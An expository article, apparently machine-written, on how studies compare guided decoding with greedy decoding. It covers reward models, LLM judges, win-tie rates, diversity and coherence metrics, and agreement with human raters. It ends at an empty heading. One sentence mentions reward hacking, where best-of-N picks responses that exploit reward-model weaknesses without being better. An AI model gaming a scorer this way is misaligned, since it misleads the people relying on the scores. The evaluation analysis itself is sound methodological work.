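# Automated metrics for comparing guided decoding with greedy decoding on helpfulness, safety and style

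## Guided decoding, the greedy baseline and the two roles of a scorer

Guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model while it writes. The model stays frozen, and an outside score influences which words or whole responses reach the reader. Researchers use guided decoding to make responses more helpful, less harmful or closer to a desired style. Its main advantage is that it avoids the expense of fine-tuning the model again whenever the goal changes. To test whether the steering helped, researchers usually compare the guided text with what the same model writes under greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text. They usually use an automatic scorer for this comparison as well as for the steering.

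### How the text gets chosen

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Greedy decoding repeatedly adds the most probable next token until the model produces its end marker. Because it chooses one token at a time, it can miss a response that is more probable as a whole but begins with a less probable token. Ordinary sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, usually after discarding the least likely tokens and adjusting the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

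Token-level guidance keeps the loop of greedy decoding and changes the quantity that it maximises. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS* (the name stands for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search), give each candidate token the score

score(token) = model score + w × reward

The model score is typically the logarithm of the token's probability. The reward is the guidance scorer's score for the text so far with the candidate token added, and w is a weight set by the researcher. To save computation, the decoder scores only the k most probable tokens (ten in the main ARGS experiments) and picks the one with the highest combined score. When w = 0, the reward has no effect and the method is the same as greedy decoding.

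Suppose someone asks whether cooked rice freezes well, and the model has three candidates for its first token. The numbers here are invented.

| | "Yes" | "Sure" | "Great" | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Reward | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | |
| Score at w = 0 (log-probability alone) | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 | "Yes" |
| Score at w = 1 | −0.31 | −0.20 | −0.80 | "Sure" |
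| Score at w = 3 | 0.09 | 1.80 | 2.20 | "Great" |

The choice moves from "Yes" to "Sure" once w passes about 0.87, and to "Great" (as in "Great question!") once w passes about 2.2. The response then opens with a word that had a probability of one in ten, and the rest of the response has to continue from it. This does not necessarily help the person with the rice. The reward model in this example scores cheerful openings highly, and a large w makes decoding favor them.

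Most reward models are trained on complete responses, but steering token by token applies them to partial ones. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that the resulting rewards can be arbitrary. Steering this way is also slow, because every candidate at every step needs its own call to the reward model. On a summarisation dataset, the paper reports an average of 19.4 seconds per generation for existing methods and 2.99 seconds for its own design, which scores all possible next tokens in one call.

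Best-of-N scores only complete responses. The model samples N of them, and the guidance scorer picks the one it rates highest. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) describe the method as widely used but susceptible to reward hacking, in which responses earn high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the reward model without being better. The method can also choose only among the responses the model has sampled. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) addresses this limit by using the reward model's gradients to insert a few steering tokens during generation.

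Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding samples a batch of candidates as well, but keeps the one that is most similar to the others. With N candidates and a metric u that compares two texts, a candidate y gets

score(y) = (1/N) × [u(y, y₁) + u(y, y₂) + … + u(y, y_N)]

so the other candidates stand in for the reference answers that nobody has written. The metric can be as simple as a count of shared words. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, tried word overlap, two measures of similarity in meaning and a language model with a grading rubric, with 30 candidates per prompt.

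### Three kinds of scorer

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a mark for the one that a rater preferred. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other, training lowers the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

(*ARGS* omits the minus sign from the formula, which would make the formula something to maximise.) The loss is 0.69 when the two responses get equal rewards, 0.13 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2.

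This formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. A reward of 3 means nothing by itself and cannot be compared with a 3 from another reward model. Training does not make the ordering reliable either. The reward model used in ARGS reached 74.58% accuracy on its validation set, so it ranked about one pair in four incorrectly.

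An attribute classifier measures something narrower, such as how toxic or how positive a text is. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on text annotated with the amount of a target attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used its predictions to adjust the token probabilities at each decoding step. Their training loss covers every prefix of a text as well as the full text, so the scorer is suited to scoring partial text, unlike an ordinary reward model.

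An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade a response or choose the better of two. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, calls these pointwise and pairwise scoring. Prometheus-2-7B, the judge that Wu and colleagues used for MBR decoding, takes the prompt, a rubric, the response and optionally a reference answer, and returns an explanation followed by a score from 1 to 5. Changing the rubric changes what the judge measures, which is convenient but makes a reported score hard to interpret without the rubric.

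### Guidance scorer and evaluation scorer

Any of these scorers can serve as a guidance scorer, which steers the decoding, or as an evaluation scorer, which compares the finished outputs with the greedy ones. The same model can do both. Khanov and colleagues used one model this way for their headline figure, a 19.56% gain in average reward over greedy decoding, though they also had GPT-4 compare the responses.

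If the same scorer guides decoding and evaluates the result, a higher score is expected even when the text is no better. For example, if a scorer assigned uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1, best-of-4 would average 0.8 and greedy decoding 0.5. A rise in the guidance scorer's own score is still worth checking for, because it confirms that the steering carried through to the finished response. Token-level guidance can fail to do this, since high scores for fragments need not add up to a high score for the whole. Other evidence is needed to show whether the responses are better for readers.

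Other studies evaluate with a held-out scorer, one that took no part in the guidance. Wu and colleagues steered with Prometheus and evaluated with GPT-4o, a much larger model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, report average reward but add win-tie rates from GPT-4, the share of prompts on which the judge rates the method's response as better than or equal to the baseline's. A held-out scorer removes the obvious circularity but leaves a subtler one, because two scorers that learned from similar preference data may make the same mistakes, and a response that benefits from a shared error will score well with both.

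### What there is to measure

Helpfulness is the degree to which a response addresses the user's request, gets the facts right and goes far enough to be useful. Raters and judges mostly assess it by comparing responses, because deciding which of two responses is more helpful is easier than scoring one out of 10.

A response is unsafe if it contains abusive or dangerous material, or gives real help to someone who intends to do harm. Researchers measure safety by counting harmful responses or by using a cost model, which is a reward model trained on judgements of harm to give worse responses higher scores.

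Style is how the text reads, including its length, tone, layout, fluency and repetitiveness. Unlike helpfulness and safety, it has no direction that is good in itself. A shorter response, for example, is an improvement only if someone wanted a shorter one. Some aspects of style can be measured without a trained scorer. To measure diversity, Khanov and colleagues divide the number of distinct two-token sequences in a response by the total number of two-token sequences, do the same for sequences of three and four tokens, and multiply the three fractions. A response that never repeats a pair of tokens scores 1, and one stuck in a loop scores close to 0.

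Helpfulness, safety and style need separate scores because a response can do well on one by doing badly on another. If a user asks how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day and the model answers "I can't help with that", the response is safe but unhelpful. Suppose a judge gives it 10 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and gives another response 3 and 8. Both average 5.5, so the average doesn't show which response is safer and which is more helpful. Single scores are still common. ARGS, for example, prompts GPT-4 to give one score from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy and insightfulness together.

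Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. They guided decoding by reward − λ × cost, where λ sets the weight on harm. For best-of-N with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, they calibrated λ at 0.6. Measured with dedicated evaluation models, responses were highly harmful when λ was left at 0, while raising it to 2.0 reduced helpfulness for a marginal gain in safety.

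GPT-4o-mini rated the same outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness, each from 1 to 10, and its ratings of best-of-N outputs hardly changed with λ. Across all methods and settings, its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. Chittepu and colleagues infer that the GPT judge merges both qualities into one impression of how good a response is. This is plausible, and it means that separate ratings from one judge may not measure separate qualities. However, comparing two automatic scorers cannot show which one people would agree with.

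### Greedy decoding as a baseline

Greedy decoding is a useful baseline because it removes the guidance, by setting w to zero, without changing the model or the prompt. It also adds no randomness, which can distort these comparisons. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 sets of answers from each of several models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which an LLM judge compares responses with a fixed set of reference responses. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the best and worst runs differed by 8.6 points, so a 3-point win over one sampled run would have been very weak evidence that a method was better.

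Greedy decoding can produce different text from the same model and prompt when the number format or hardware changes. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models greedily in two common 16-bit number formats on identical hardware, and the text differed on 49 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. This happens because a rounding difference decides between the two leading tokens when their scores are almost equal, and the rest of the response follows from the chosen token. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19% of the answers from one 3-billion-parameter model changed between right and wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar divergence when the type or number of graphics processors or the batch size changes. Du and colleagues got identical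 text on every run within one format and a controlled set-up, so producing the guided and greedy text on the same configuration avoids this problem.

A more serious weakness is that greedy decoding can be too easy to beat. It follows a single path, and once a phrase has repeated, further repetition becomes more likely. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop that only a length limit ends. How much this matters depends on the model. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested models that write long chains of reasoning on competition mathematics, and counted a response as looping if some 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, and QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. Several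 instruction-tuned models looped little. Where the greedy text does loop, almost any disturbance will improve it, so a guided method gets credit for choosing good text when it only broke the loop.

Ordinary sampling is the control for that, because it varies the text without guidance, and it sometimes beats greedy decoding. Song and colleagues found that greedy decoding did better than the average sampled run in most of their comparisons. The exception was AlpacaEval, which has fairly easy open-ended requests. There, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 26.8% of comparisons with greedy decoding and an average of 29.2% with sampling. Tests of guided decoding for helpfulness and style tend to use similar open-ended prompts. On AlpacaEval, Wu and colleagues report that MBR with Llama-3-8B gained 3.5 points over greedy decoding. The settings differ, so the sampling gain can't be subtracted from the MBR gain,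 but the 2.4 points from sampling alone are not small beside 3.5.

The methods also differ in how much computation they use. *ARGS* gives a formula in which each new token takes one pass through the language model and k passes through the reward model. With k = 10 and a reward model as large as the language model, as in that paper, each token takes eleven passes, compared with one for greedy decoding. Best-of-N takes about 2N passes per token position, N to write the responses and N to score them, so best-of-5 or best-of-6 is the fair comparison for this version of ARGS.

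Some studies do match the computation budget. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which scores text in blocks, gives every search schedule it compares the same total computation. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) steers by the ratio between a preference-tuned model's probabilities and those of the same model before that tuning. This requires running two models at each token, and the baselines include best-of-2. On one Llama model and one set of prompts, the average reward from the paper's evaluation scorer was 0.68 for greedy decoding, 0.85 for best-of-2 and 2.21 for the paper's method. By that scorer, at least, the extra computation accounts for little of the gain.

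Another reason best-of-N is a demanding baseline is that it can use the same guidance scorer as the token-level method, so the comparison isolates what token-by-token steering adds, which may be nothing. In the tests by Chittepu and colleagues, best-of-N balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of the token-level methods, and the dedicated evaluation models scored every token-level method as less helpful than the unguided model.

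## How papers on guided decoding measure improvement over greedy

Khanov and colleagues evaluated ARGS against greedy decoding using average reward, diversity, coherence and a comparison by GPT-4. Several later papers adopted these measures, sometimes with changes. Each measure can rise without the responses getting better, and the ARGS results show how.

### The ARGS experiment

The main experiment used LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, and HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. Each item has a prompt and two responses, and crowd workers marked the response they found more helpful and harmless. Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses. Starting from that fine-tuned model, they then trained the reward model on the pairs of responses. The language model and the reward model therefore shared their starting weights and were trained on the same conversations.

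Responses could be up to 128 new tokens long, or roughly 100 words. For the main results, Khanov and colleagues set the reward weight w to 1.5 and the number of candidate tokens k to 10, because these values gave the best average reward on validation data. The baselines were greedy decoding and three other unguided methods. Top-k sampling draws each token from the most probable ones (40 here), and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. Contrastive search penalises tokens that would make the text resemble what came before.

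| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence | ARGS's win-tie rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.732 | 0.619 | 0.544 | 64.33% |
| Top-k sampling | 5.476 | 0.783 | 0.551 | 54.33% |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.117 | 0.813 | 0.542 | 55.33% |
| Contrastive search | 5.245 | 0.824 | 0.470 | 62.00% |
| ARGS | 6.872 | 0.670 | 0.526 | |

### Average reward

ARGS raised the average reward from 5.732 to 6.872, as scored by the reward model that steered it. This is a gain of 19.9%, close to the 19.56% in the paper's abstract, but the percentage means little because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every reward would cut the gain to 7% without changing the ranking of responses. The problem appears in the paper's results for LLaMA-7B before fine-tuning, where ARGS raised the average from 3.981 to 5.026, a larger percentage gain (26%) but a smaller difference (1.05, compared with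 1.14).

The difference is easier to interpret. Under the loss formula for reward models, if one response scores 1.14 higher than another, the predicted probability that a rater prefers it is σ(1.14) = 0.76. So if every pair of responses differed by this amount, the reward model would predict that people prefer ARGS to greedy decoding on 76% of prompts. This prediction is probably too high, because ARGS chose its tokens to score highly under the same reward model.

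Choosing w and k by average reward makes the problem worse. Separate validation prompts guard against settings that happen to suit the test prompts, but the chosen settings can still suit the reward model's mistakes. Choosing by reward also reduced coherence. Khanov and colleagues describe coherence as comparable to greedy decoding's at weights of 0.5 and 1, and as degrading when the weight is too large. Average reward kept rising beyond the weights at which coherence held up, before it fell too, so choosing by reward led to a weight of 1.5.

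A smaller experiment in the same paper partly separates the reward model that guides decoding from the one that scores the outputs. Khanov and colleagues used language models from Meta's OPT family and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), another dataset of paired responses. They guided decoding with a reward model of either 125 million or 350 million parameters, and scored all the outputs with the larger one. ARGS beat greedy decoding even when guided by the smaller model. This is better evidence than the headline figure, though both reward models were trained on the same dataset and may well share errors.

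### Diversity and coherence

With "n-gram" for a sequence of n consecutive tokens, the formula for diversity is

diversity(y) = (unique 2-grams / all 2-grams) × (unique 3-grams / all 3-grams) × (unique 4-grams / all 4-grams)

If each word is a token, the text "tell me more tell me more" has five 2-grams, three of them different, and four 3-grams, also with three different. Its three 4-grams are all different. The diversity is 0.6 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.45.

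An example in the ARGS appendix shows that a response can score higher on diversity without being more helpful. A user asks what materials to look for in a winter glove that is lightly insulated but weather resistant. The greedy response is that the question is unclear, followed by a request to explain "winter glove". The ARGS response is a recommendation of leather, followed by seven consecutive sentences that begin "They are also". Counted by words, the ARGS response has a diversity of about 0.54, while the greedy response has a perfect 1 because it never repeats a pair of words. The ARGS response is repetitive, and its claim that leather gloves are waterproof is doubtful, but it is at least an attempt to answer the question.

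Length explains part of this. A longer response has more chances to repeat a phrase, so a method can score lower on diversity just because it writes longer answers. The measure also doesn't count repetition across responses, so a model that gave every user the same paragraph, with no repeated phrases in it, would score 1 each time.

On average, ARGS had higher diversity than greedy decoding, 0.670 compared with 0.619. Some of the greedy responses got stuck in loops. In one example, the question of how many strings of Christmas lights the user wants to connect appears three times in the greedy response. But the other three unguided methods all had higher diversity than ARGS, so a gain over greedy decoding on this measure isn't evidence that the reward model helped.

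Coherence compares the response with the prompt. An embedding model called SimCSE turns each of them into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. With a for the prompt's vector and b for the response's, coherence is their cosine similarity:

coherence = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

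The name is misleading, because the formula measures whether the response is on the same topic as the prompt, not whether its sentences fit together. A response that copied the prompt word for word would get a perfect score. Responses that give opposite advice, such as "you can take these two medicines together" and "you can't take these two medicines together", have almost the same words and are likely to get similar scores, although one could be dangerous.

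It is therefore hard to say how much coherence a good response should have. ARGS lowered coherence slightly with the fine-tuned model, from 0.544 to 0.526, and raised it from 0.426 to 0.456 with the model before fine-tuning. Differences this small are weak evidence about quality, though a large fall would be a useful warning that the text had drifted off topic.

### The GPT-4 comparison

For the fourth measure, Khanov and colleagues randomly sampled 300 test-set prompts and asked GPT-4 to score two responses to each on a scale of 1 to 10. They randomised the order of the responses, since a response's position can affect a judge's preference, and cited earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time.

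The prompt in the appendix differs slightly from the article's list of criteria. It has GPT-4 rate "the harmlessness, helpfulness, and level of detail" of the responses, with depth and creativity among the factors to consider. This may favour longer responses, and several of the published greedy examples are one or two sentences long.

ARGS won or tied on 64.33% of prompts against greedy decoding, but on only 54.33% against top-k sampling. With 300 prompts, sampling error is five to six percentage points in either direction, so the top-k result is consistent with no advantage, even if there were no ties. GPT-4 and the reward model also seem to rank the baselines differently. Greedy decoding had the highest average reward of the four unguided methods, yet it lost to or tied with ARGS most often. This fits the concern that greedy decoding is a weak baseline on open-ended prompts.

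The win-tie rate has a more basic problem, which is that it counts a tie as a success for the guided method. Let W, T and L be the shares of prompts on which a method wins, ties and loses, so that W + T + L = 1. Two equally good methods win equally often, which means that W = L = (1 − T)/2. The win-tie rate of each is then

W + T = (1 − T)/2 + T = (1 + T)/2

If two methods are equally good, the expected win-or-tie rate is 50% with no ties and 60% when a fifth of the comparisons are ties. It reaches 64.33% when 28.7% of the comparisons are ties (2 × 0.6433 − 1).

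ARGS won or tied on 193 of the 300 prompts (64.33%) and lost on 107. Neither the article nor its appendix gives the number of ties. With 20 ties, ARGS would have won 173 to 107. With 86, the two methods would have been level at 107 wins each, and with 120, greedy decoding would have won 107 to 73. There were probably some ties, because a tie only required GPT-4 to give both responses the same score out of 10.

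Tie rates vary widely. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) reports wins, draws and losses separately. Its method, AISP, adds random noise to the model's internal state just before each token is chosen, scores the finished responses with a reward model, and shifts the noise towards the values that led to high rewards. GPT-4 compared AISP with best-of-N on 100 pairs of responses in each setting, and the results are averaged over three trials. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published figures.

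| Dataset, language model and guidance scorer | AISP wins | Draws | Best-of-N wins | AISP's win-tie rate | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Llama-3-8B, UltraRM | 51.3% | 6.7% | 42.0% | 58.0% | +9.3 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B, Eurus | 32.3% | 34.7% | 33.0% | 67.0% | −0.7 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B, UltraRM | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% | 0.0 |

The win-tie rate puts these results in the wrong order. AISP's rate is lowest in the setting where it had a real lead, and 67% in a setting where it lost slightly more often than it won. In the last row, AISP and best-of-N each have a 75% win-tie rate against the other.

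Across the twelve settings, the draw rate ranged from 5.7% to 50%, and it exceeded 28.7% in four. AISP and best-of-N both search for responses that the same reward model scores highly, so their responses may be more alike than those of ARGS and greedy decoding, which may make ties more common. Even so, these rates show that GPT-4 can declare ties often enough to eliminate the ARGS advantage.

A paper can report the shares of wins, ties and losses, or count each tie as half a win. The second option gives two equally good methods a win rate of 50% each, whatever the tie rate.

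### What later papers kept and changed

*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) kept all four measures, including the sample of 300 prompts for GPT-4. At each step, its method chooses among several language models, picking the model and token with the highest estimated reward for the finished response, after a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The baselines were an earlier guided-decoding method applied to each language model separately, and best-of-N. These are reasonable baselines for a method that combines models, but the results do not include a comparison with plain greedy decoding.

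The treatment of average reward is harder to defend. The charts show a normalised reward,

normalised reward = (r − r_min) / (r_Collab − r_min)

where r is a method's average reward, r_Collab is Collab's, and r_min is the minimum reward for the dataset. Collab scores exactly 1 by construction, and the apparent size of its lead depends on r_min. Suppose Collab averages 6.0 and a rival 5.9. The rival's normalised reward is 0.98 if the minimum is 0, but 0.5 if the minimum is 5.8.

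Chakraborty and colleagues report win-tie rates between 50.00% and 73.75% but don't report the tie rates. In one of the seven setups, Collab's win-tie rate against best-of-N was 50.00%, so it lost half of the comparisons, and if even one was a tie, it lost more often than it won. The sample size is also uncertain. The abstract gives a rate of 71.89%, but the nearest possible rates with 300 prompts are 71.67% and 72.00%, so the number of judgements was probably not exactly 300.

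Wang and colleagues also lead with average reward and the win-tie rate. Their method replaces the original reward with a fixed bonus for responses above a threshold and nothing for those below it. The original reward model sets the threshold separately for each prompt, and the stated aim is still to raise the average original reward. That average is therefore not an independent check, even though the decoder uses a different reward. The paper's win-tie rates against its baselines average more than 66%. Two equally good methods would reach 66% if they tied on 32% of prompts.

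Kanai and colleagues made more changes. They reported draws, repeated the randomised methods three times, gave standard deviations, and moved diversity and coherence to an appendix. They still reported the percentage gain in reward, which has no useful meaning when the reward is negative. Their "up to about 40%" improvement over best-of-N corresponds to a rise from −2.38 to −1.39.

The AISP paper uses two reward models, UltraRM and Eurus, to guide decoding, and reports that UltraRM did the final scoring. If UltraRM scored every row of the results, the Eurus-guided half is a test with a held-out scorer. AISP's lead over standard best-of-N is smaller in that half than in the UltraRM-guided half for all six pairings of dataset and language model.

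| Experiment | Guidance scorer | Evaluation scorers | Baselines | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanov and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Reward model trained from LLaMA-7B | Same reward model, diversity, coherence, GPT-4 | Greedy and three other unguided methods | None |
| Khanov and colleagues, SHP | OPT reward model, 125 or 350 million parameters | OPT reward model, 350 million parameters | Greedy | None |
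| Chakraborty and colleagues | Reward model based on Mistral-7B | Same target reward, diversity, coherence, GPT-4 | Guided decoding with one model, best-of-N | None |
| Kanai and colleagues | UltraRM or Eurus | UltraRM, diversity, coherence, GPT-4 | Best-of-N, ARGS and RE-Control, another guided method | None reported |

Kanai and colleagues independently tested ARGS as a baseline. Its average reward was below that of best-of-N in all twelve settings, often by a wide margin. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna-7B and UltraRM, ARGS averaged −11.53 and best-of-N −3.08. Best-of-N chose from 1,024 responses per prompt, so it used far more computation than ARGS.

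Kanai and colleagues attribute the poor result to scoring partial text with a reward model meant for complete responses. This can't be the whole explanation, because Khanov and colleagues also steered with a reward model trained on complete responses. ARGS may work better when the language model and the reward model share weights and training data, as they did in the original experiment. ARGS turns into greedy decoding as the reward weight w approaches zero, and Kanai and colleagues tried weights as low as 0.00001 when tuning it on ten prompts. But they give no greedy results, which would have helped explain the poor result by showing whether steering made the text score worse than no steering.

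Developers' own comparisons can show that a method raises a particular score with the models and settings they chose. The ARGS results from Kanai and colleagues suggest that these gains may not carry over to other models. Showing that people would prefer the guided text requires either human ratings or an automatic scorer known to agree with them.

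## Agreement with human raters on helpfulness

Khanov and colleagues cited a figure of over 80% for GPT-4's agreement with people. It comes from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations for comparing chat models. Both the judges and the responses have changed a great deal since then. Readers also can't tell from such a percentage whether a judge is good enough unless they know what counted as agreement and how often people agree with each other.

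### Measures of agreement

In an agreement study, several people and a scorer rate the same responses independently. If they choose the better of two responses, raw agreement is the share of prompts on which the scorer and a person give the same answer. When researchers treat the human choice as correct, they call this share pairwise accuracy. For a reward model, pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response people preferred gets the higher reward.

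Raw agreement can be high by chance, particularly when one method wins most of the comparisons. Suppose a person and an LLM judge each compare guided and greedy responses to 100 prompts, with these invented results.

| | Judge prefers guided | Judge prefers greedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person prefers guided | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Person prefers greedy | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

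They agree on 62 + 12 = 74 prompts. But the person chose the guided response 70% of the time and the judge chose it 80% of the time, so even if their choices were unrelated, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.32

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A judge that always chose the guided response would agree with this person on 70% of prompts, only four points lower, but its kappa would be 0.

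Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two raters, missing ratings, and scales on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is.

Agreement also depends on the number of possible answers. Two raters who choose at random between two responses agree half the time, but only a third of the time if "tie" is an equally likely third answer. So raw percentages from studies with different answer options aren't comparable.

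### Why human agreement is the yardstick

People often disagree about which response is better. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that experts comparing MT-Bench conversations chose the same label out of three 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49.

Disagreement between raters limits how often any judge can agree with them. Suppose one response to each prompt is better, and each rater independently picks it 80% of the time. Two raters then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of prompts. A perfect judge would agree with a single rater on only 80% of prompts, and a judge as reliable as the raters would agree on 68%. In this case, an agreement rate of 70% would mean that the judge was slightly better than a typical rater.

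Some studies compare the judge with the majority vote of several raters, which gives higher agreement. In the same example, the majority of three raters is right on 90% of prompts. The perfect judge therefore agrees with the majority on 90%, and the judge that is only as good as one rater agrees on 74%.

The same reasoning applies to the reward model in ARGS, which has an accuracy of 74.58%. Another crowd worker might have agreed with some of its rankings that seemed incorrect.

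However, real raters' errors are not independent. If most raters mistake a confident wrong answer for a correct one, an automated judge that scores it as correct will agree with them more than a judge that scores it as wrong.

### Single responses and whole methods

A judge can be unreliable on single prompts and still identify which decoding method is better on average, provided its errors cancel out. Suppose people prefer the guided response on 48% of prompts and the greedy response on the other 52%. One judge gets a random quarter of prompts wrong, so it gives the guided method a win rate of 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.25 = 49%. Another judge gets only 10% of prompts wrong, but always in favour of the guided response, so it gives a win rate of 58%. The second judge agrees with people more often (on 90% of prompts compared with 75%) but ranks the wrong method first.

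Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured how often older metrics ranked two systems differently from human ratings. Across 1,324 pairs of machine translation systems, the rankings differed for 14% of pairs with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, and for 10% with BERTScore, which compares meanings using embeddings. Across 136 pairs of summarisation systems, they differed about 30% of the time with even the best metrics.

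Wei and Jia then used resampling to separate the causes. Most of the metrics' error was bias, which scoring more outputs would not remove. They defined true quality as the average of unlimited human ratings, so human ratings were unbiased by definition, but a limited sample of them was noisy. Metrics could therefore be better than people at picking the better translation system when there were few human ratings or the two systems were close in quality. In one translation competition, the human evaluation of a pair of systems disagreed with most metrics, and a second round of human evaluation agreed with those metrics.

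A small human study isn't always better evidence than a good metric. But if a metric is biased towards one decoding method, testing it on more prompts doesn't remove the bias and only makes the wrong result look more certain.

### LLM judges

The broadest recent evidence comes from *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Each item had ratings from at least three people. The study calculated Krippendorff's alpha for panels of three people, then recalculated it after replacing one person's rating with the model's. If alpha falls, the model usually agrees with people less than they agree with each other.

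MultiPref is the dataset closest to a comparison of guided and greedy responses. In it, people say which of two responses they prefer and how strongly. SummEval has ratings of summary quality, and Persuasion has ratings of how persuasive a text is.

| Panel | MultiPref | SummEval | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
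| Two people and GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Two people and Qwen3-14B | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Two people and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

On MultiPref, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human raters better than another human rater did. This is encouraging, though agreement among the human raters was low. On Persuasion, human raters agreed with each other slightly more, but all eleven text judges lowered agreement (alpha), the best of them to 0.18. A judge that works for one kind of preference may therefore fail on another that seems similar.

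Omar and colleagues also applied a replacement test, explained below. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). The number of passes rose to 95 (47%) when a judge needed to pass with only one of up to five prompting methods. This looser rule is generous, since each extra prompt gives the judge another chance to pass by luck. Even under it, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17, so choosing a recent model from a leading company does not guarantee a pass.

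A reference answer can help a weaker judge. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models as judges, all weaker than GPT-4o, on five datasets in which people had chosen between two responses. GPT-4o wrote the references for most of the datasets. The researchers prompted each judge to check facts against the reference and treat it as an example of a good response. Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order swapped.

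Average accuracy was 79.1% with references, 73.7% with a similar prompt but no reference, and 72.3% with an earlier standard prompt. The gain over the similar prompt was 7.1 points on a set of deliberately misleading pairs and 5.8 points on MT-Bench. But on MT-Bench, a different prompt without references reached 76.5%, almost the same as the 76.7% with references. The wording of the prompt can therefore matter as much as the reference.

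The judges also agreed with each other more often when they had references, 81.4% of the time compared with 76.6% without them. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of shared grounding, but it could also mean that the judges picked up the same preferences from GPT-4o. In a test of guided decoding, a reference from another model may bias the results towards whichever method writes more like that model. Human-written references avoid this problem, and Shi and colleagues found that good ones helped even GPT-4o. However, they are expensive, and an open-ended request can have many good answers that look nothing like the reference.

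### Reward models

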